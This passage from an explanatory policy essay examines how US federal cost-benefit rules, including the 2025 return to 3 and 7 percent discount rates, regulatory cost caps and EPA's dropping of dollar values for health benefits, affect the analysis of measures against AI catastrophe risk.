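The calculation should include dangers that the measure doesn't affect, because people saved from AI could still die in a nuclear war or a pandemic. By Ord's estimates, the existential risk from everything except AI is about 7 percent over the next century, or 0.07 percent a year. Adding this to a 2 percent discount rate lowers the present value of a constant yearly loss only from 50 years' worth to 48.

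Background risk matters far more when growth cancels the discount rate. With both at 2 percent and no background risk, the sum of future losses is infinite. A background risk of 0.07 percent a year makes it finite, at about 1,400 years of current consumption. Lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in 1,000 would then be worth about $26 trillion in American consumption alone. The same reduction would be worth $2.3 trillion if we counted only the deaths of everyone in the country, at $7 million each.

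## The return to 3 and 7 percent since January 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14192 on January 31, 2025. In section 6(b), he directed OMB to revoke Circular A-4 (2023) and its appendices and reinstate the 2003 version. OMB did so on February 12. The present value of the measures described earlier, which prevent a global catastrophe at the end of a decade, fell from $1.04 trillion at 2 percent to $945 billion at 3 percent and $646 billion at 7 percent.

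The change took longer to reach some agencies' everyday tools. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offers software called COBRA that estimates the health benefits of cleaner air. EPA told users on September 30, 2025, to switch to 3 and 7 percent, according to *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, a post by EDGI, a group that tracks federal environmental websites. The software still used 2 percent by default, so users had to enter the older rates by hand.

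OMB's list of memoranda through late June 2026 includes no newer version of Circular A-4, and no court appears to have ruled on the revocation by early December. But the rates could change again. Graham and Noe, who both worked at OIRA when it introduced the 3 percent rate, expect some of the Biden administration's changes to return, perhaps in modified form (*Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review?*, 2026). An analysis would stay useful for longer if the agency also reported its results at 2 percent.

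### Arguments over the revocation

The order contains no economic argument about discounting. Its stated purpose is to reduce what people and companies spend complying with regulations. The 2023 revision worked against that aim. Stuart Shapiro, a former OIRA analyst, writes in The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* that the revision's changes, including the lower discount rate, generally made the analysis more favorable to regulation.

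Some of those changes were unrelated to discounting. William Pizer, one of the 2023 peer reviewers, told E&E News that the revision also weighted a rule's effects on people by their income (*Trump's 10-for-1 Regs Order Jettisons Rulemaking Revamp*, 2025). Someone could reasonably oppose that weighting and still accept a 2 percent rate, but the White House revoked the whole document.

Part of the reversal is economically defensible. Several of the peer reviewers had recommended a main rate of about 3 percent, and restoring the old rates makes new analyses comparable with twenty years of earlier ones. These reasons support the 3 percent rate much better than the 7 percent rate, which none of the reviewers is known to have defended. They also do not justify keeping the 2003 text, and Cordes, who had wanted 3 percent, wrote in February 2026 that a revision was warranted.

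Opponents also question whether the revocation was legal. EDGI cites experts who say the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act of 2000 requires peer review of OMB's guidance on benefit-cost analysis. OMB held such a review in 2023, but almost ten months after the executive order it had not asked for peer review or public comment on the reversal. The objection is serious because OMB named the Act in 2023 as one of the legal bases for Circular A-4.

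OMB could reply that the 2003 text already went through public comment and expert review, and that the Act does not require a second review of it. A court might accept this, but the evidence has changed since then. The reviewers in 2003 saw a historical return on ten-year Treasury notes of 3.1 percent after inflation, while OMB's forecast for 2026 is 1.6 percent.

The order includes a clause denying anyone a right to sue under it, but such a clause cannot cancel a statutory duty. A lawsuit against a particular rule or repeal is probably a more practical way to raise the issue. Viscusi's warning that courts might reject a rate defended only by citing OMB applies at least as much to 7 percent as it did to 2 percent.

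### Rates for a safety research budget

A federal program to fund AI safety research falls under Circular A-94, not Circular A-4. OMB revoked the 2023 version of Circular A-94, along with three of its four appendices, on April 8, 2025, eight weeks after the 2023 version of Circular A-4 was revoked, and reinstated the 1992 text. This raised the main discount rate for public investments to 7 percent. The rate had been 3.1 percent for ordinary estimates and 2.0 percent for estimates that already allowed for risk.

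Shulman and Thornley's package sets aside $10 billion for AI research and governance. With the benefit again ten years away, this spending breaks even at a 3.1 percent discount rate if it lowers the probability of a global catastrophe by 1 in 94,000. At 7 percent, it has to lower the probability by 1 in 65,000. The 1992 text requires an additional calculation that raises public costs by 25 percent, which increases the required reduction to 1 in 52,000.

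OMB kept the remaining appendix, Appendix C, which it updates every year with forecasts of Treasury interest rates. The real rates it issued in March 2026 run from 1.1 percent for three years to 2.0 percent for twenty or thirty. OMB states that these rates apply only to narrower questions such as leases, not to regulatory analysis or benefit-cost analysis of public investment, so they do not replace the 3 and 7 percent rates even though they are newer. An analyst who wrongly applied the ten-year rate of 1.6 percent to the measures above would get a benefit of $1.08 trillion instead of $646 billion.

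The government may therefore discount the rent on an AI laboratory at 2 percent or less and the benefits of the research done there at 7 percent. Some difference is defensible because rent is a fixed obligation, similar to a payment on government debt. But analysts should account for the chance that the research fails by lowering the estimated probability of its benefits rather than by raising the discount rate.

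### Which AI decisions need an analysis

The discount rate matters only if somebody has to do the calculation. Many decisions about AI don't require one:

| Decision | Federal guidance | Real discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| An agency requires AI developers to test their models | Circular A-4 (2003) | 3 and 7 percent |
| An agency requests money for safety research | Circular A-94 (1992) | 7 percent |
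| An agency chooses between leasing and buying a testing center | Appendix C of Circular A-94 | 1.1 to 2.0 percent |
| An agency restricts exports of AI chips | Circular A-4 (2003), unless the rule is exempt | 3 and 7 percent |
| Congress writes and passes an AI law | None | None |
| AI companies make voluntary commitments | None | None |

Voluntary commitments need no analysis because no agency is issuing a rule, even if the White House negotiates them and they cost the companies as much as a regulation would. Congress can also pass a law without an analysis, but an agency that later writes significant rules to carry out the law usually has to analyze them.

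The threshold for a full analysis has also returned to a yearly economic effect of $100 million. President Biden had raised it to $200 million, and Graham and Noe doubt that anyone had checked whether analyses of rules with effects between those amounts were worth their cost. President Trump revoked Biden's order, as the Economic Policy Institute's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review* notes, so an AI rule with an effect of $150 million a year is again above the threshold.

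Export controls on AI chips are harder to classify. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on remote access, in which a company uses chips in another country without importing them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The rule also requires licenses for many chip shipments to five more countries, including Singapore and Brazil. It took effect on November 19 as an interim final rule, a type that can take effect before the public comments.

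The 1993 order exempts foreign affairs rules from benefit-cost analysis, except those on trade in non-defense goods. Commercial AI chips plausibly fall within that exception, so a large export rule would still need an analysis. Executive Order 14192, which limits regulatory costs, more broadly exempts any rule issued for a national security function. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives protecting national security as the rule's purpose, so the cost limits probably do not apply. The announcement contains no estimate of the rule's costs or benefits.

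### Caps on the cost of regulation

Under Executive Order 14192, an agency that proposes or issues a new regulation must identify at least ten existing ones to repeal and, as far as the law allows, offset the new costs by eliminating existing costs. In fiscal year 2025, the total cost of all new regulations, minus the savings from repeals, had to be "significantly less than zero." From 2026 on, OMB sets a yearly cost allowance for each agency.

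These limits apply only to costs. Suppose one rule costs AI companies $2 billion a year and prevents expected losses of $20 billion a year, while another costs the same and prevents nothing. Both use up the same amount of an agency's allowance, even though the first has a net benefit of $18 billion a year.

A new AI regulator would have trouble finding old regulations of its own to repeal. For cases like this, the order directs OMB to work out how savings at one agency might offset costs at another. OMB can also exempt whole categories of rules, and an agency could argue that a rule against AI catastrophes serves national security. There was no general shortage of repeals, since Korte (2026) reported in July that 702 cuts were in the pipeline (*Trump ramps up war on regulations with 702 cuts in pipeline*).

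OIRA also has less time to review deregulatory actions, because its acting head cut the review period in October 2025 from 90 days to 28, and to 14 for repeals of certain rules that agencies consider unlawful. The same memo, according to The Regulatory Review, exempts agencies from quantifying certain benefits of deregulation, such as "increases in the scope of private freedom." If an agency repealed a rule that required safety tests for AI models, OIRA would have 28 days to review the agency's estimate of the added danger.

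### Benefits without a dollar value

In January 2026, EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles, which contribute to heart disease, lung disease and early death. *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, 2026) describes the change, which first appeared in a rule on gas turbines.

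The turbine rule costs industry about $22.6 million a year, according to Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped From EPA Assessments*. EPA has in the past valued each prevented death at roughly $12 million, so preventing two deaths a year would justify the rule's cost. EPA still reports changes in emissions, but readers can't easily compare tons of pollution with dollars.

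The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) reported that the new practice would cover every proposal from EPA's air office. In October, EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Additional Reconsideration Standards of Performance* (2026), on looser rules for oil and gas wells, gave the economic gains from 2027 to 2050 in discounted dollars and listed the emissions increases in a separate table.

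If an agency puts a dollar value on a repeal's savings but not on its harm, the repeal passes a cost-benefit test at any discount rate, however many people it harms. Suppose that such a repeal saves companies $100 million a year from 2027 to 2050. Discounted to 2025, the savings are worth $1.64 billion at 3 percent and $1.07 billion at 7 percent. The higher rate makes this repeal look slightly worse, whereas it usually makes a repeal look better when the harm comes later than the savings. Farber (2026), in *Phantom Deregulatory Savings*, called the large savings EPA claimed from its repeals a house of cards.

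EPA's reason, quoted in Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, was that its earlier estimates gave the public "a false sense of precision." The concern is legitimate because a single dollar figure can hide a lot of uncertainty, but EPA could have reported a range of dollar estimates instead of none. Farber, an environmental law professor, also points out in Legal Planet's *Is This the End of Cost-Benefit Analysis?* that estimates of compliance costs are uncertain too, and often wrong.

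An agency could make the same argument much more easily about AI, because nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, whereas researchers have studied the health effects of fine particles for decades. Farber writes that if courts accept EPA's refusal to quantify the harm from air pollution, it will be hard to argue for quantifying many other benefits.

Courts may not accept it. Graham and Noe argue that judges increasingly expect agencies to show that a regulation does more good than harm. They cite *Michigan v. EPA*, in which the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that EPA had to consider costs before regulating power plants. They also cite a 2026 case in which a Texas court threw out a Federal Trade Commission rule on mergers, partly because the agency had not adequately shown that the rule's benefits were reasonable in relation to its costs. Jeff Holmstead, who ran EPA's air office under President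 George W. Bush, is more doubtful. In remarks to NPR that his law firm, Bracewell (2026), reposted, he said that agencies have to consider both costs and benefits but that courts have not told EPA how.

If Graham and Noe are right, an agency that wants to regulate AI has good reason to estimate the benefits even if OMB doesn't insist on it. Otherwise, a company that sues over an expensive testing rule could point to a large cost and no comparable benefit.

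### Omission compared with discounting

Leaving a benefit out of an analysis lowers the estimated net benefit more than discounting it at a higher rate does. Shulman and Thornley's package costs $400 billion and has a net benefit of $246 billion at a 7 percent discount rate. Even at 20 percent, far above any rate OMB has required, its gross benefit would be about $205 billion, or half its cost. If an agency puts no dollar value on the deaths prevented, the analysis shows a net loss of $400 billion at every discount rate.

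Leaving out part of a benefit can also matter more than the choice between the federal rates. Counting only half of a benefit ten years away has the same effect as raising the discount rate from 3 percent to more than 10 percent. An agency might do this without noticing, for example by counting only the deaths an AI catastrophe would cause in one industry or through one kind of attack.

The 1993 order still requires agencies to consider benefits they cannot quantify, so a missing dollar value does not legally mean zero. The deciding official can read a description of the danger and conclude that preventing it is worth $400 billion. But the description does not show whether $40 billion or $4 trillion would also be reasonable.

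### Presenting an AI catastrophe under the 2003 text

The 2003 text leaves analysts considerable freedom. In it, OMB wrote that high-quality analysis "requires competent professional judgment" and that no formula can replace that judgment, as The Regulatory Review notes. For AI, the most useful option is probably to report the break-even reduction in risk, which also avoids the false precision that worried EPA.

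Suppose a rule on testing AI models costs $2 billion a year. A global catastrophe would kill at least 181.5 million Americans on Shulman and Thornley's assumptions, a loss of about $1,270 trillion at $7 million per death. The table shows how much each year's spending would have to lower the probability of a global catastrophe. It includes 2 percent as an additional test:

| When the protection comes | 2 percent | 3 percent | 7 percent |
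|---|---|---|---|
| The same year | 1 in 635,000 | 1 in 635,000 | 1 in 635,000 |
| Ten years later | 1 in 521,000 | 1 in 473,000 | 1 in 323,000 |
| Thirty years later | 1 in 351,000 | 1 in 262,000 | 1 in 83,000 |

The agency could then ask several experts how much they think the rule would lower the risk, as part of the formal uncertainty analysis that OMB requires for a rule this expensive. If one expert says 1 in 10 million and another says 1 in 10,000, the rule fails in every cell of the table on the first estimate and passes in every cell on the second. The agency would then know to focus on that disagreement rather than on the discount rate.

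An agency that prefers not to put a price on lives can report the cost per expected death prevented. If the rule lowers the risk in the same year by 1 in a million, it prevents an expected 181.5 deaths for $2 billion, or about $11 million each. That is slightly below the Transportation Department's main value of $11.8 million, so the rule would only just pass the department's test for safety measures.

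Losses to later generations need separate treatment because they depend heavily on the discount rate. An agency could report deaths discounted at 3 and 7 percent in its main results, then add these losses at 1 or 2 percent in the extra calculation that the 2003 text allows. It should state that the addition includes losses to people not yet born, so that readers who don't think such losses should count could ignore it without redoing the analysis.

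None of this would exempt the rule from the cost cap. Even if every expert agreed that the rule passed, it would still add $2 billion a year to the agency's regulatory costs, and the agency would have to offset that amount by repealing other rules or obtain an exemption.
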